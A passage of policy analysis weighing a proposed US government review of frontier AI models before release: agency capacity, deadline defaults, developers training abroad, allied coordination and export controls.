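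Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government and run its review alongside the tests that developers already conduct, so that it adds little time. CAISI lacks the staff to do this. The specimen rule approves a model if the agency misses its deadline, so an overstretched agency would let dangerous models through unexamined. If missing the deadline meant refusal instead, the agency could block a harmless model by doing nothing. The safety case for automatic refusal is strongest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, but that is also when a court is most likely to treat refusal as an unlawful restraint on speech.

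A developer could respond by training abroad. It could rent American chips in Norway or Germany, where BIS does not require a licence to supply them to most customers. Congress could apply the rule to American companies and their affiliates wherever they train, and could require foreign developers to comply before selling in the United States. The EU AI Act already covers models sold in Europe regardless of where their developers trained them. Neither US measure would stop a Chinese company from training a model for customers outside the United States.

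Rasser accepts that restrictions can push customers towards Chinese models, but argues that a scheduled 30-day review is a "known, priceable cost", unlike a sudden shutdown. He also hopes that American approval would help sales abroad, as a federal security certification did for cloud services. The comparison is weak because the cloud companies were selling to the government that issued the certificate, while a foreign buyer may not care whether the American government has approved a model.

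Agreements with other countries would leave developers fewer places to relocate. Rasser suggests that allies first recognise one another's security evaluations, then adopt common tests and only later align their export controls. Sanders and Casar would make export controls part of an effort to prevent superintelligence worldwide. A domestic training rule would make that effort more credible, because the United States would be asking other countries to accept limits it also imposed on its own developers.
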